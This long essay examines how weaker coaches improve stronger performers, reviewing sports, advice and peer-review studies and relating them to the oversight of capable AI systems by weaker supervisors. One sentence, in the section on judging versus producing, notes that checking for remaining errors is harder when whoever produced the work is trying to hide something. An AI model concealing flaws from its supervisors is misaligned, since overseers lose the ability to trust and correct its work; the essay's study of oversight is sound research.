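# How weaker coaches improve stronger performers, and what transfers to AI

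## What coaches do and what makes a coach weaker

Coaching means improving someone else's performance without performing in their place. *Personal Best* (Gawande, 2011), a surgeon's essay on whether other professions should have coaches as athletes do, traces modern coaching to American college sport in the 1870s, when Harvard and Yale began playing football against each other. Yale soon hired a head coach, Walter Camp, who set up coaches for individual positions, kept detailed records on each player and planned every game. Harvard preferred the British view that trying so hard was unsporting, and beat Yale only four times in three decades.

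Nearly every elite tennis player has a coach, and the coach would usually lose to the player. Gawande noticed this while watching Rafael Nadal on television. Bela Karolyi, who coached Olympic gymnasts, could not do a split. In professional tennis, golf and skating, athletes hire their coaches and can fire them. Tennis365's *How much does a tennis coach get paid by the biggest names* (2026) reports large fees at the top of the game. The fees are evidence that players believe in coaching, which is weaker than evidence that coaching works, but players with this much at stake have some reason to judge its value correctly.

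The same arrangement now occurs with AI. People instruct and correct systems that do some tasks better than they can, and small AI models comment on the work of larger ones. In each case, the performer is the person or AI system doing the work, and the coach is whoever tries to improve that work without doing it. A weaker coach is one who would do the task worse than the performer.

### Three kinds of weaker coach

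Some weaker coaches were once as good as the performer and have aged. Surgeons may get slower with their hands as they age, but they keep most of their knowledge of what a good operation looks like. Robert Osteen, a retired surgeon with whom Gawande had trained, watched Gawande operate and filled a notebook with suggestions. Harvard School of Public Health's *Should health professionals have coaches?* lists two of them, a different position for the elbow and a better place to stand for the light.

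Other coaches were never as good as the people they coach. Still others are as able as the performer but have less time or information. For example, a senior lawyer might spend an hour reviewing a contract that a colleague took two weeks to draft. The senior lawyer would write an equally good contract given the same two weeks, but a worse one in an hour.

Only the coach who was never as good as the performer resembles a person supervising an AI system that surpasses people. A retired surgeon can draw on the memory of making the same decisions at the same level, and the lawyer can settle any doubt by putting in more hours. A person whose AI system does something better than any human ever has can do neither, so the success of former champions as coaches is poor evidence about that situation. Much supervision of AI is still easier than this, as when an engineer reviews code they could have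 written in a week.

A coach who is only slightly weaker than the performer shares nearly all of the performer's understanding of the task, so results from such pairs may not hold when the coach is much weaker.

### What a coach can supply

Gawande writes that coaches "observe, they judge, and they guide". A longer list is more useful here because its items require different things of the coach.

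Observation means watching the performance from outside and recording what the performer does not notice. Gawande paid for a lesson with a young tennis professional, who drew his attention to his feet as he served. Gawande's right leg was dragging a few inches behind his body. He estimated that a few minutes of tinkering added at least ten miles an hour to his serve. The professional had played for a college team and was quite possibly the better player, but he did not need to be better to see the leg. The violinist Itzhak Perlman told Gawande that the physical sensation of playing makes it hard to hear oneself accurately, and the soprano Renée Fleming said that singers do not hear what the audience hears. If they are right, the handicap comes from performing itself, and becoming more skilled does not remove it.

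Prompting means giving a question, hint or instruction that leads the performer to use knowledge it already has. Maxwell Perkins, the editor of Hemingway and Fitzgerald, seems to have worked mostly this way. One of his writers said Perkins never gave orders but suggested "what you want to do yourself".

Error flagging is more direct. The coach tells the performer that something is wrong, with or without saying how to fix it. By the time Gawande interviewed Perlman, Perlman's wife Toby had spent forty years telling him when a passage was too fast or too mechanical. She is a concert-level violinist herself, so she is hardly a much weaker coach, and even she sometimes had to ask another expert to describe the sound before she could work out the fault.

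A coach can also improve performance through practice design, which means choosing what to work on between performances and for how long. Dorothy DeLay, who taught Perlman at the Juilliard School, expected her students to practise at least five hours a day by their teens, following a fixed routine of scales, études and concertos.

A coach's effect on motivation is harder to establish. Scientific American describes a study, funded by UK Sport, in which Barlow and colleagues interviewed 16 athletes who had won gold at a major championship and 16 who had competed at that level without winning a medal, matching the groups by sport, age and gender. All of them said their coaches had given them technical support, and the gold medallists also reported thorough emotional support. However, the medallists gave these accounts after winning, which may well have led them to remember their coaches more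 favourably.

The last item is outside information, such as a scouting report on the next opponent. A coach needs access to provide it, but no ability at the sport.

### Why judging can be easier than producing

Weakness looks most damaging when a coach flags errors, since the coach has to judge work they could not have produced, but for some tasks this is not a great obstacle. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as an everyday example. Solving the puzzle requires trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a finished grid only requires looking for a repeated digit.

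*The Future of Facts* (2026), a paper on AI models that produce text, separates three sources of this gap:

- Recognition is easier than recall, as anyone knows who has failed to remember a name and then picked it out of a list.
- Many computational problems take far more work to solve than to check, a difference that computer scientists study as the relation between the problem classes P and NP.
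- Taste outruns ability. A reader can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to write it, or even to explain what makes it so.

Some direct evidence comes from AI. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then checked their own solutions step by step. Human annotators supplied the ground truth, an independent way to find out whether an answer or action was right. All three models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, except on a few problems. A model that approved every step would have scored exactly the share it had written correctly, so only the margin above that share is evidence of real checking.

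Wei's counterexample is the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to propose and years to test. Much coaching advice is also slow to check, because it may take a season to see whether a change to an athlete's training works. Preparing an answer key, or a thorough set of automatic tests for a piece of software, can make slow checking quick.

How much a coach's weakness matters also depends on which judgment the coach has to make. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, points out in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large body of code but can much more easily decide whether a bug is real once somebody points to it. This ability helps much less with establishing that no errors remain, because that requires searching everywhere, and the search is even harder if whoever produced the work is trying to hide something.

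### When coaching helps and when it harms

Even a coach with good judgment will sometimes interfere with work that was going well. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) studies critics (AI models that comment on another model's work) that interrupt AI systems during a task, and it sets out how to account for this interference. The same accounting applies to any coach.

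Suppose that a performer attempts the same tasks twice, once alone and once with coaching. Let p be the failure rate without coaching. The recovery rate, r, is the share of would-be failures that coaching turns into successes. The disruption rate, d, is the share of would-be successes that coaching turns into failures. Then:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The first term counts what coaching rescues and the second what it spoils. Coaching helps when the first is larger, and rearranging gives the condition p > d/(r + d). With r = 20% and d = 5%, the break-even failure rate is 5/25, or 20%. Per 100 tasks:

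| Failures without coaching | Failures recovered | Successes disrupted | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 3.5 | +2.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 4.5 | −2.5 |

Vasudev and colleagues rightly call the condition elementary, but it implies that a coach who helps a performer at first can hurt them once they improve. If the performer's failure rate falls from 30% to 10%, the effect of coaching goes from a gain of 2.5 points to a loss of 2.5 points. The coach still recovers the same share of failures (r) and spoils the same share of successes (d), but there are fewer failures to recover and more successes to spoil. If the coach speaks up less often and both rates fall in the same proportion, for example to r = 4% and d = 1%, the effects are smaller but the break-even failure rate is still 20%. To lower it, the coach has to become more selective, so that d falls proportionally more than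 r.

In practice, r and d will not stay fixed as the performer improves. Recovery probably gets harder, because the easy mistakes disappear first and a weaker coach is least able to help with what is left. Disruption could fall or rise. A better performer may recognise bad advice and ignore it, as a tennis player who can fire the coach is certainly free to do. But a coach may mistake an unfamiliar good move for an error, and a performer inclined to obey will then give it up.

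Repeated coaching is subject to the same arithmetic. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, studied AI models that revise their own answers over several rounds, using the same two rates under other names. If the rates stay constant, accuracy converges to r/(r + d) whatever the starting level. In the example above, that is 80%. A performer who starts at 70% rises to 72.5% after one round and about 74.4% after two, while one who starts at 90% falls to 87.5% and then about 85.6%. Curves of this shape fitted their results well on eight models and eight datasets. Their third corollary shows that if a perfect check protects every correct answer, d is zero and accuracy rises towards 100%. This is why access to ground truth can matter more than the coach's own ability.

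### Language models, prompts and elicitation

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes answers by predicting one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on a huge number of internal values, which training adjusts so that the model's output comes closer to given examples or earns a higher score. A prompt is the text that a user gives to the model, and it doesn't change those values. Elicitation means getting a model to show abilities it has but does not display by default, either with a better prompt or with a little extra training. It is the closest thing in AI to prompting in the coach's sense, although a prompt to a model can also carry outside information or flag an error.

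How much elicitation can achieve depends on headroom, the gap between what a performer does now and the best it could do. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) examined supporting software that strong models built around weaker ones, and found that the benefit depended on how much unused ability the weaker model had. The helpers were stronger than the models they helped, so the result concerns headroom and not weak coaches, but it explains why gains tend to shrink as the model being helped gets better.

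Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, found much the same with stock phrases such as "think step by step". Five techniques of this sort raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 3.9 to 4.7 percentage points in eight model set-ups that did not already reason before answering. The same five made no measurable difference in four set-ups that reason by default, which were already doing what the advice recommended. Another technique, in which the model first writes itself a background document, lowered accuracy by 2.95 points.

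*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) gives the clearest example of advice that turns from useful to harmful. Khan wrote a strict prompt for school mathematics problems that told the model to use only the numbers given and no outside common sense, and compared it with a simple request to think step by step. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 97 out of 100 with the strict prompt and 93 with the simple one. With the strict prompt, it solved every problem it had solved with the simple prompt, plus four of the seven it had failed. In one of those four, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests will not come; with the simple prompt, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests twice.

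On the later GPT-5, the same rules did worse, scoring 94.0% against 96.4% on 1,317 problems, or about 31 fewer correct answers. Khan argues that GPT-5 no longer needed the protection and followed the rules too literally. The advantage on GPT-4o rests on four problems in a single run, so it could be luck. The loss on GPT-5 comes from a much larger sample.

When coaching achieves nothing, the coach still does not know why. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that an ability a model has but does not show can be impossible to distinguish, from behaviour alone, from one it lacks. They propose to study the difference by measuring how many bits of predictive information training adds to the model. Human coaches have no such measure. Gawande's complication rates fell for years and then stopped falling, and he could not tell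 from the figures alone whether he had reached his limit or had picked up habits that nobody had pointed out.

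## Head coaches who were stars and head coaches who were not

Professional sport allows a fairly direct test of whether a coach needs to have been good at the task, because game results and head coaches' playing careers are both public. If past ability matters, teams led by former stars should win more games than the quality of their squads would suggest. Studies of basketball in the United States and soccer in Germany have reached conflicting results.

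Hardly any head coach could still hold a place in the team. In the basketball study described next, the former stars were 51 years old on average and had stopped playing at least roughly 17 years earlier. So the study compares two kinds of weaker coach, those who once played at the top level but have aged and those who never reached it.

### Former All-Stars in the NBA

Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011), in *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, studied the National Basketball Association (NBA), the top American league, over the seven seasons from 1996–97 to 2002–03. Their data cover 219 coach-seasons, each being one coach's record with one team in one season. Of the 68 coaches, 26 had never played in the NBA, 26 had played there but were never All-Stars (the players picked each year as the league's best), and 16 had been All-Stars.

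The table gives the percentage of games won. The last three columns cover teams that changed coach and include each team's results for four seasons, even if the new coach left sooner.

| Coach's playing career | All coach-seasons | Three seasons before the change | New coach's first season | First four seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the NBA | 44.5 | 43.2 | 35.4 | 41.0 |
| NBA, never an All-Star | 48.8 | 42.8 | 39.1 | 46.3 |
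| NBA All-Star | 53.3 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 49.9 |

The first column overstates how well former All-Stars did as coaches, because they took over better teams. Compared with the team's own past, winning percentage over four seasons rose 3.0 points under former All-Stars and 3.5 points under other former players, but fell 2.2 points under coaches who had never played in the NBA. By this measure, having played in the league helped, but having been a star did not help further. The All-Stars did start faster, with winning percentage up 3.1 points in their first season from the season before, compared with a rise of 0.4 for other former players and a fall of 5.0 for coaches who had never played in the NBA. The groups are small, with 17 new coaches who had never played in the NBA and only 13 former All-Stars.

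Goodall and colleagues then adjusted for squad quality, using each team's player payroll relative to the rest of the league. They also used team fixed effects, which give each team its own baseline, so the comparison is between different coaches of the same team. Depending on the adjustments, winning percentages were 5.9 to 11.4 points higher under coaches who were former All-Stars.

Teams with famous coaches might win more because good teams attract famous coaches. To deal with this, the three economists used instrumental variables, which make a team more likely to have a former star as its coach but affect winning in no other way. These included whether the coach was born or went to college in the team's home state, his position as a player and his height. The estimated advantage of a former All-Star rose to 17 points with team fixed effects and 23 without.

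These larger figures may be unreliable. Height was one of Goodall and colleagues' two strongest instruments, but they recorded it as zero for every coach who had never played in the NBA, so it does little more than indicate whether a coach played there. If former players differ from other coaches in some further way that wins games, the estimates will also reflect that difference.

Their best-known result is that a typical former All-Star is worth about six places in a league of 29 teams, compared with a coach who never played in the NBA. They multiply five All-Star seasons, close to the average for this group, by 2.3 percentage points per season to get 11.5 points, or about nine extra wins in an 82-game season. But 2.3 is the largest of five estimates, and the other four lie between 0.7 and 1.0. Using 1.0 gives about four extra wins and perhaps two or three places. The calculation also compares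 the All-Star with all other coaches, not just those who never played.

The 2.3 comes from the version that holds age and coaching experience constant. But former All-Stars tended to have less experience as NBA head coaches than others of their age, so a club that hires one will often get a less experienced coach.

Goodall and colleagues also tested whether former stars helped expensive squads more than cheap ones. Of 24 estimates, 12 were positive and 12 negative, and only one was statistically significant. Better players did not seem to need a coach who had been a better player, at least within the NBA, where every squad is very good.

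Goodall and colleagues concede that a trait such as tenacity might produce both a great player and a successful coach. They reply that coaches with more All-Star seasons as players had more success, as one would expect if playing expertise were the cause. This reply is weak, because more tenacious players would presumably also have more All-Star seasons.

### The opposite result from the same league

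Pijanowski (2024), in *Do experts make better leaders*, examined NBA head coaches in three ways and found no advantage for former stars in any of them. Only a minority of the top head coaches in the league's history had been outstanding players. The outstanding players who became head coaches had poor records as a group. Among all the head coaches of a single season, former stars as a group had the worst results, and those who had been in the league without excelling as players had the best.

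The historical comparison is weak evidence, because outstanding players are also a minority among ordinary coaches. In the earlier study, 16 of the 68 coaches had been All-Stars. The other two comparisons do conflict with what Goodall and colleagues found, and there are several possible reasons.

Controls may explain part of the difference between the two findings, but not all of it. Pijanowski reports no adjustment for squad quality in the abstract, and without one, a star who takes over a bad team will look like a bad coach. But former All-Stars also came first in Goodall and colleagues' unadjusted averages.

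The period studied also matters. Marginal Revolution's *Model this NBA coaches and Adam Smith* (2021) quotes figures from Kevin Pelton of ESPN. In 2001–02, which falls within the earlier study, 13 former All-Stars with 60 selections between them worked as head coaches. Among everyone who coached in 2019–20 or 2020–21, only Doc Rivers had been an All-Star, and he was selected once. If Pijanowski's single season is recent, the group of former stars may contain very few people, and one coach's bad year could put the group last.

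The two studies also measure success differently. Goodall and colleagues averaged over every team and season, whereas a list of the top coaches in history picks out exceptional careers. The two measures can rank groups of coaches differently even in the same data. Former All-Stars had the highest winning percentage as coaches between 1996 and 2003, but none of them won a championship, while coaches from both other groups did.

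*Professional Playing Experience Does Not Lead to Professional Coaching Success* covers 1997 to 2007, which overlaps with the period in which All-Stars appeared to do well. It reports a correlation of −0.05 between playing experience and winning percentage for 38 NBA coaches, and similar figures for baseball and American football. With only 38 coaches, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.27 would fit the result. In Goodall and colleagues' data, the length of a coach's playing career alone accounts for 3.9% of the variation in winning percentage, a correlation of about 0.20, so the two findings are compatible, although the papers' titles suggest otherwise. The later study also required the equivalent of three full seasons as a head coach, which excludes coaches who were sacked early.

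*The longitudinal validity of performance-based promotion in the NBA* (2024) reports an intermediate result, a "notable, yet weak" relationship between performance as a player and as a coach. That is probably the best summary of the NBA evidence. Having been a good player seems to help somewhat, but it is less clear that having been a great one helps more.

### Coaches who move between clubs in Germany

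A study of German soccer had a better way of separating a coach's effect from the team's. In *The Contribution of Managers to Organizational Success*, Muehlheusser, Schneemann and colleagues (2016) counted 192 mid-season dismissals of head coaches in the Bundesliga, the country's top league, over the 21 seasons from 1993–94 to 2013–14. Many of these coaches went on to coach another club.

Suppose a team averages 1.5 points per game under coach A and 1.2 under coach B, with three points for a win and one for a draw. If the team's underlying strength has not changed, the difference of 0.3 is due to the coaches. If B then moves to another club and C later takes over there, we can compare B with C in the same way, and therefore A with C, even though A and C never worked at the same club. Muehlheusser and colleagues made these comparisons for the whole league at once. They kept only coaches who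 had lasted at least 17 matches at a club, which left 103 coaches at 29 clubs, including 44 who had worked at more than one club.

Among those 44, a coach at the 80th percentile earned 0.30 points per game more than one at the 20th, or about ten points over a 34-match season. The league average was 1.41 points per game. Five extra points would have saved 33 of the 63 teams that finished in a relegation or relegation play-off position. Some of the spread between coaches must be luck, which widens any ranking of individual estimates. But luck doesn't explain all of it, because estimates based only on earlier seasons helped to predict later results, raising the share of variation explained from 14% to 19%.

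The adjusted ranking differs a good deal from one based on points alone. Giovanni Trapattoni, who had worked at a rich club, Bayern Munich, had the second-best average of the 44 coaches but ranked 36th after adjustment for the teams he coached. Jürgen Klopp ranked first, at 0.46 points per game above the median coach. The method works badly for coaches with only one club. Thomas Tuchel, who coached only Mainz in these data, ranked first among all 103 coaches, while Mainz ranked last among the clubs, presumably because the calculation gave Tuchel credit that belonged to the team. The method also assumes that a club's strength stays fixed for 21 seasons, but adding yearly budgets hardly changed the order of the coaches.

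Muehlheusser and colleagues then compared coaches who had been professional players with those who had not. Teams under former professionals earned 0.107 fewer points per game, or 0.100 fewer after adjusting for budgets. This difference amounts to between three and four points a season, about a third of the gap between a good and a poor coach. Whether a coach had played for a national team made almost no difference.

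The penalty is less certain than it looks, because only 14 of the 103 coaches had not been professionals. Several seasons under the same coach are also not independent evidence. Goodall and colleagues allowed for this in their NBA figures, but the German study grouped its observations by half-season instead of by coach. With so few coaches in one group, its true margin of error is probably wider than the reported one. I would not conclude from 14 coaches that a professional career makes anyone worse at coaching, but the result makes a large benefit unlikely in this league.

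### Three theories of what a playing career is worth

Schleu, Krumm and colleagues (2023), in *High Performers = Better Leaders?*, collected data on all 407 head coaches in the same league from its first season, 1963–64, to 2018–19. Of these coaches, 309 had been professional players. The researchers tested three theories that make different predictions about good players who become coaches.

According to the theory of expert leadership, which Goodall and Bäker proposed in 2015, people lead skilled workers better when they know the work from experience. Such leaders make better-informed decisions. They understand what motivates the people they lead, so they can set realistic goals and judge performance fairly. They also hire able people, because they do not feel threatened by them. Some of these benefits take time to appear, since a good signing may not improve the team until a season later.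 The theory therefore predicts a clear advantage at the start that grows over the years.

A second theory is that players give more credit and support to a coach who represents what they want to be, as a former star does from the start. Under this theory, the former star's advantage is clear at first and then fades, because players come to judge the coach by what he does for the team.

The performance requirements theory, by contrast, predicts that a player's record will be almost unrelated to his results as a coach, whether early in his coaching career or later, because playing soccer well calls for different abilities from planning, directing and motivating a squad.

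Schleu and colleagues measured playing ability by matches played and by the marks the magazine *Kicker* gives players after each match. They measured coaching by points per game, the ratio of goals scored to goals conceded, and the number of matches coached, over the coach's first three seasons. They adjusted for where the team had finished before the coach arrived. Their measure of association works like a correlation, with zero meaning no link. They took 0.30 as the smallest value that the first two theories would predict at the start.

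The correlation between matches played and points per game was 0.00 in the first season, 0.02 in the second and −0.04 in the third. The margin of error for the first season runs from −0.12 to 0.12, which rules out a correlation of 0.30 but not a small one. Other combinations of measures gave similar results. The comparison of former professionals with everyone else produced only one significant result, a small advantage in goal ratio in the first season (0.09), which then disappeared. Midfielders, whose position 54 soccer experts had rated the most complex, were not an exception.

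Over their whole coaching careers, players with better marks from *Kicker* had slightly better records, with an association of about 0.17 for points per game, but they also got better teams to coach. A player's marks correlated at 0.25 with the previous standing of the first team he took over. After accounting for that standing, the link between marks and first-season points fell to 0.02.

The evidence here is not a completely fair test of the expert leadership theory, because coaches rarely stay long enough for slow benefits to show. Schleu and colleagues found 77 coaches who had spent three seasons at one club. Over those seasons, the association between player marks and points per game rose from −0.25 to 0.01 to 0.21, in the direction the theory predicts. But the change was not statistically significant, and most of the other measures did not rise in the same way.

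The disagreement with the NBA results is also smaller than it seems. The basketball data imply a correlation of 0.20 for length of playing career, which would count as small on the scale that Schleu and colleagues used.

### Who gets the job

All of these studies cover only people whom a club chose to hire, and clubs may demand more from some candidates than from others. Suppose coaching talent is distributed identically among former stars and people who never played professionally, but clubs hire any star from the top half and only non-players from the top tenth. The average star they hire would then be at the 75th percentile of talent, and the average non-player at the 95th. Anyone who compared their results would conclude that playing at a high level makes someone a worse coach, although in this example it has no effect. The same difference in hiring standards could also hide a real benefit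 of having played.

Muehlheusser and colleagues suggest that something like this explains their result. Former professionals in Germany often begin as head coaches in the top two divisions, as Franz Beckenbauer, Jürgen Klinsmann and Matthias Sammer did. Coaches without a famous name have to start lower down and reach the Bundesliga only after doing well there. They argue that in the NBA, former players usually prove themselves in a junior post first. Of the 30 head coaches for the 2016–17 season, 13 had played in the NBA, and 11 of those had held another coaching job before becoming an NBA head coach.

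Those figures cover all former players, so they do not rule out Pijanowski's suggestion that stars are more likely to skip working as an assistant. If so, some of their poor results would come from missing that training rather than from having been stars. Individual cases do not settle the question. According to the Los Angeles Times' *JJ Redick isn’t alone* (2024), Steve Kerr, Steve Nash and Derek Fisher all became head coaches with no coaching experience, and won 66%, 57% and 29% of their games respectively. Coaches told The Ringer (2024) that a beginner's success depends much more on the players available than on the coach's own history.

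Schleu and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out people who tried to become head coaches and failed. They do not expect this to matter much, because they have data on every coach the Bundesliga ever employed. Those data are enough to describe the coaches who got the job, but not to show how the rejected candidates would have done, which we need to know to say whether playing ability helps. Their separate analysis of coaches who started at the top and coaches who started lower down does not resolve this, because it compares better former players with worse ones and leaves out those who never played professionally. Random assignment would remove the problem, and experimenters have done this with advisers in much simpler games.

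### What head coaches do apart from coaching

A head coach also decides who plays and how the team plays, and often has a say in which players the club signs. A team can therefore improve under a new coach without any player getting better. Goodall and colleagues wanted to count all of this, so they did not adjust for injuries or for how long the best players were on court, both of which depend partly on the coach. They also mention that a famous former player may find it easier to recruit other great players, which would benefit the club but is separate from helping someone else perform.

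Tactics probably explain part of the difference between German coaches. Muehlheusser and colleagues measured attacking style by goals scored per point won, and found that it depended much more on the coach than on the club. The more successful coaches appeared to prefer defensive soccer. Part of this pattern comes from the measure itself, because a team that wins more points gets a lower attack rating unless its goals rise in proportion.

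None of these studies includes a team without a coach. The 0.30 points per game is the difference between good and poor coaches, and even poor coaches may be much better than none. The lack of teams without a coach also makes it impossible to calculate a recovery rate or a disruption rate from league results.

Laboratory tests measure more directly what coaches can see and judge. In *Does Playing Experience Improve Coaching?*, Gründel, Schorer and colleagues (2013) tested 73 men in Germany: 18 near-beginners at soccer, 18 experienced players, 17 coaches at a low amateur level and 20 at a higher one. In one test, the men watched several minutes of a match and then tried to pick out the scenes they had already seen from a set of ten. The near-beginners recognised between 1.6 and 2.0 fewer scenes than the other groups, which did about equally well.

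In another test, the video stopped at a moment when a player had to act, and each man named his first choice and then any other realistic options. Coaches named more options, averaging 2.3 to 2.5 against 2.0 to 2.1 for players. Two independent coaches rated the first choices, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Experienced players had one apparent advantage: they noticed that a player had vanished from the picture about 1.7 seconds faster than the lower-level coaches did. But those coaches were about 14 years older, and reaction time was strongly related to age.

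The groups differed most in how often they pointed out errors. Gründel and colleagues asked each man to give a halftime talk to an imaginary team that was losing 1–0. Coaches made between five and six critical remarks on average, experienced players about three and beginners fewer than two. Experienced players offered more encouragement than the coaches did. The higher-level coaches differed little from the lower-level ones. Because the team was imaginary, the study does not show whether the criticism would have helped.

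The coaches in both groups had played for about 23 years on average, mostly as amateurs, so the tests cannot separate what they learned by playing from what they learned by coaching. Gründel and colleagues wanted to include coaches who had never played, but could not. Many of the Bundesliga coaches without a professional career had probably also played as amateurs, perhaps for decades. They were weaker than their players, but much better than someone who cannot play at all.

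## Advice from good and poor players of the same game

Experimenters can avoid the hiring bias in league results by randomly assigning an adviser to each learner. Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022), in *Tips From the Top*, ran a series of studies on advice with 8,693 adults. Advice from the best players of a game helped new players no more than advice from other players did, although the new players believed it had helped more.

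### The word game and the darts

The main game was Word Scramble, in which a player has 60 seconds to find words on a four-by-four board of letters. A word must have at least three letters and run through adjoining squares without using any square twice. Young (2022) notes in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice* that players got better over six rounds, so the game involves some skill that good advice might improve.

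Levari and colleagues first had more than 1,100 online participants play three rounds and then say which of 100 earlier players they would like advice from. Most wanted to hear from the top scorers.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* describes the main experiment. The 100 advisers each played six rounds, wrote advice for future players and rated its quality. The researchers randomly divided 2,085 new players into two groups. One group played a round, read advice from a randomly chosen adviser and played five more rounds. The other group played six rounds without advice. The first round gives a baseline for each player, and the group without advice shows how much people improve through practice alone.

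Humintell's *Do the Best Performers Give the Best Advice?* (2022) reports that advice tended to improve performance, but the best performers' advice was, on average, no more useful than anyone else's. An experiment with darts gave a similar result.

With 100 advisers, the true correlation between an adviser's score and the usefulness of the advice could be as high as about 0.2, even if the measured correlation were exactly zero. Good players may therefore be slightly better advisers, but a large advantage is unlikely, especially given the darts result.

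The best performers in the word game had played for only six minutes, so they were not experts in the usual sense. Their scores probably came from a large vocabulary or a talent for spotting words quickly, which nobody can pass on in a paragraph of advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about talented and less talented beginners than about experts and novices.

It also concerns advice on how to do something, not tips that supply outside information. Young points out that a billionaire investor might be unable to teach anyone to invest, but the investor's choice of shares could still be worth copying.

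### Why more advice looked like better advice

Players who received a top performer's advice thought it had helped them more, though they knew nothing about its author. The top performers also believed they had given the best advice. Humintell describes a further study in which 300 people read the advice without using it and guessed how effective it would be. They too preferred the top performers' advice, so the preference must have come from the text itself rather than from anything that happened during play.

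Two assistants who did not know the hypotheses scored the advice on seven properties that might explain why it impressed people, including how authoritative, articulate and obvious it was and how easy it would be to act on. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people thought the advice was and how much they thought they had improved, but it did not correlate with how well the advice worked.

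Players had five one-minute rounds to use the advice. Perhaps they could follow only one good suggestion at a time, so the rest of a long list would have been wasted. Young adds that a longer list might have been more useful to people with time to absorb it, but the researchers did not test this.

These results weaken the case for judging coaches by how satisfied their performers are. A tennis player who hires a coach for a season has much more time to judge the advice than someone playing a word game, but could still mistake plentiful advice for good advice.

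The mistake also affects which advice people follow. Researchers measure the weight of advice by how far someone moves from a first estimate towards the adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found that people moved 48% of the way when they thought the adviser was good and 32% when they thought the adviser was poor. Once the analysis accounted for these perceptions, the actual accuracy of the advice did not help predict how much people used it.

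### How skill can make advice worse

In Levari and colleagues' experiments, skill made no difference to the advice. One reason skill might make advice worse is that practice makes knowledge automatic. Levari and colleagues give the example of a gifted baseball hitter who has played every day since childhood and may not think to tell a beginner about balance and grip. Paul's *Four secrets to lift the curse of expertise* quotes Ken Koedinger, who studies learning at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that experts can articulate only about 30% of what they know. That number can only be approximate, because knowledge that people cannot express is hard to measure.

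Experts may not notice what they are leaving out. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) reports that expertise made people more confident that they could explain a topic, and that they were surprised by the gaps when they tried. More education did not prevent this in people's own specialities. An adviser who writes a page of tips and gets no questions may never discover the gaps.

Experts also misjudge what beginners will find hard. In an experiment by Pamela Hinds, published in 1999 and described by OpenSesame, people predicted how long someone who had never used a mobile phone would need to learn simple tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. The more expert they were, the more they underestimated the time. A coach who makes this error will move on too soon or set too much at once.

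School algebra provides another example. Students tend to do worse on an equation such as 4x + 20 = 80 than on the same problem told as a story, in which Ana works four hours, receives $20 in tips and goes home with $80, and the student has to find her hourly wage. A student who cannot manipulate symbols can still take 20 from 80 and divide by four. Many teachers expect the equation to be easier, because they think students must master equations before they can solve stories.

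Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, studied this misjudgment by asking 48 trainee secondary school teachers to rank problems by how difficult students would find them. Those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to treat equations as a prerequisite for story problems. Lo (2006), in *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge*, repeated the ranking task with 40 trainees, and those who knew more algebra also made this error more often.

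Neither study shows that learning mathematics causes the blind spot. According to Lo, the trainees who ranked the problems badly in the first study had also taken fewer courses on how to teach mathematics, so a lack of training about students may explain their rankings. Textbooks may also contribute, since Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers’ and Researchers’ Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, found that the wrong predictions closely matched the order of difficulty implicit in textbooks. One trainee Lo interviewed knew a lot of algebra and still ranked the problems much as students experience them, so the blind spot is not inevitable.

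These studies measured judgments about learners, and a teacher who judges learners poorly might still teach them well. *Bothered by abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001) measured what the learners achieved. Experts and beginners explained an electronic wiring task to novices. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. In a second study, novices taught by beginners wired the circuit better than those taught by experts and reported fewer problems with the instructions.

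But when the novices moved on to a different task in the same field, those taught by experts did better. Hinds and colleagues attribute this to the abstract concepts, which apply to more than one circuit. Levari and colleagues tested people for only a few minutes, and only on the game the advice was about, so their experiments would have missed such an advantage. Advice from good performers may therefore help more over a whole career, even if it is no better than poor performers' advice for the next attempt.

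### When the recipient is the stronger party

In all the studies of advice and instruction above, the people receiving help were beginners or close to it. The studies show that better performers do not necessarily give better advice, but they do not show that a weak adviser can help an expert. Levari and colleagues paired players at random, so some must have received advice from someone worse than themselves. However, the study mainly compared better advisers with worse ones, not each adviser with the recipient.

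Cognitive load theory, which treats limited working memory as the main constraint on learning, also gives a reason for caution. According to the theory, good instruction helps novices by supplying structure they have not yet learned. Experts already have that structure, so the same instruction may be redundant for them, a pattern known as the expertise reversal effect.

A few experiments do include recipients who were better than their advisers. In *Understanding the Effects of Receiving Peer Feedback for Text Revision*, Patchan and Schunn (2016) randomly assigned 189 undergraduates in a large course to receive comments on their writing from either only stronger writers or only weaker writers. The stronger writers benefited equally from both kinds of reviewer, while the weaker writers often benefited more from weaker reviewers.

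Patchan and Schunn's explanation divides reviewing into three steps: detecting a problem, diagnosing it and choosing a way to fix it. A strong writer can often do the last two alone. In such cases, a weak reviewer can help just by pointing out a confusing paragraph that the writer missed.

Patchan and Schunn (2015) found that weaker reviewers wrote more praise, while stronger reviewers described more problems and offered more solutions. Stronger reviewers also described more problems in poor papers than in good ones, but weaker reviewers did not. A weak reviewer may therefore give a strong writer about as much criticism as they would give a weak writer.

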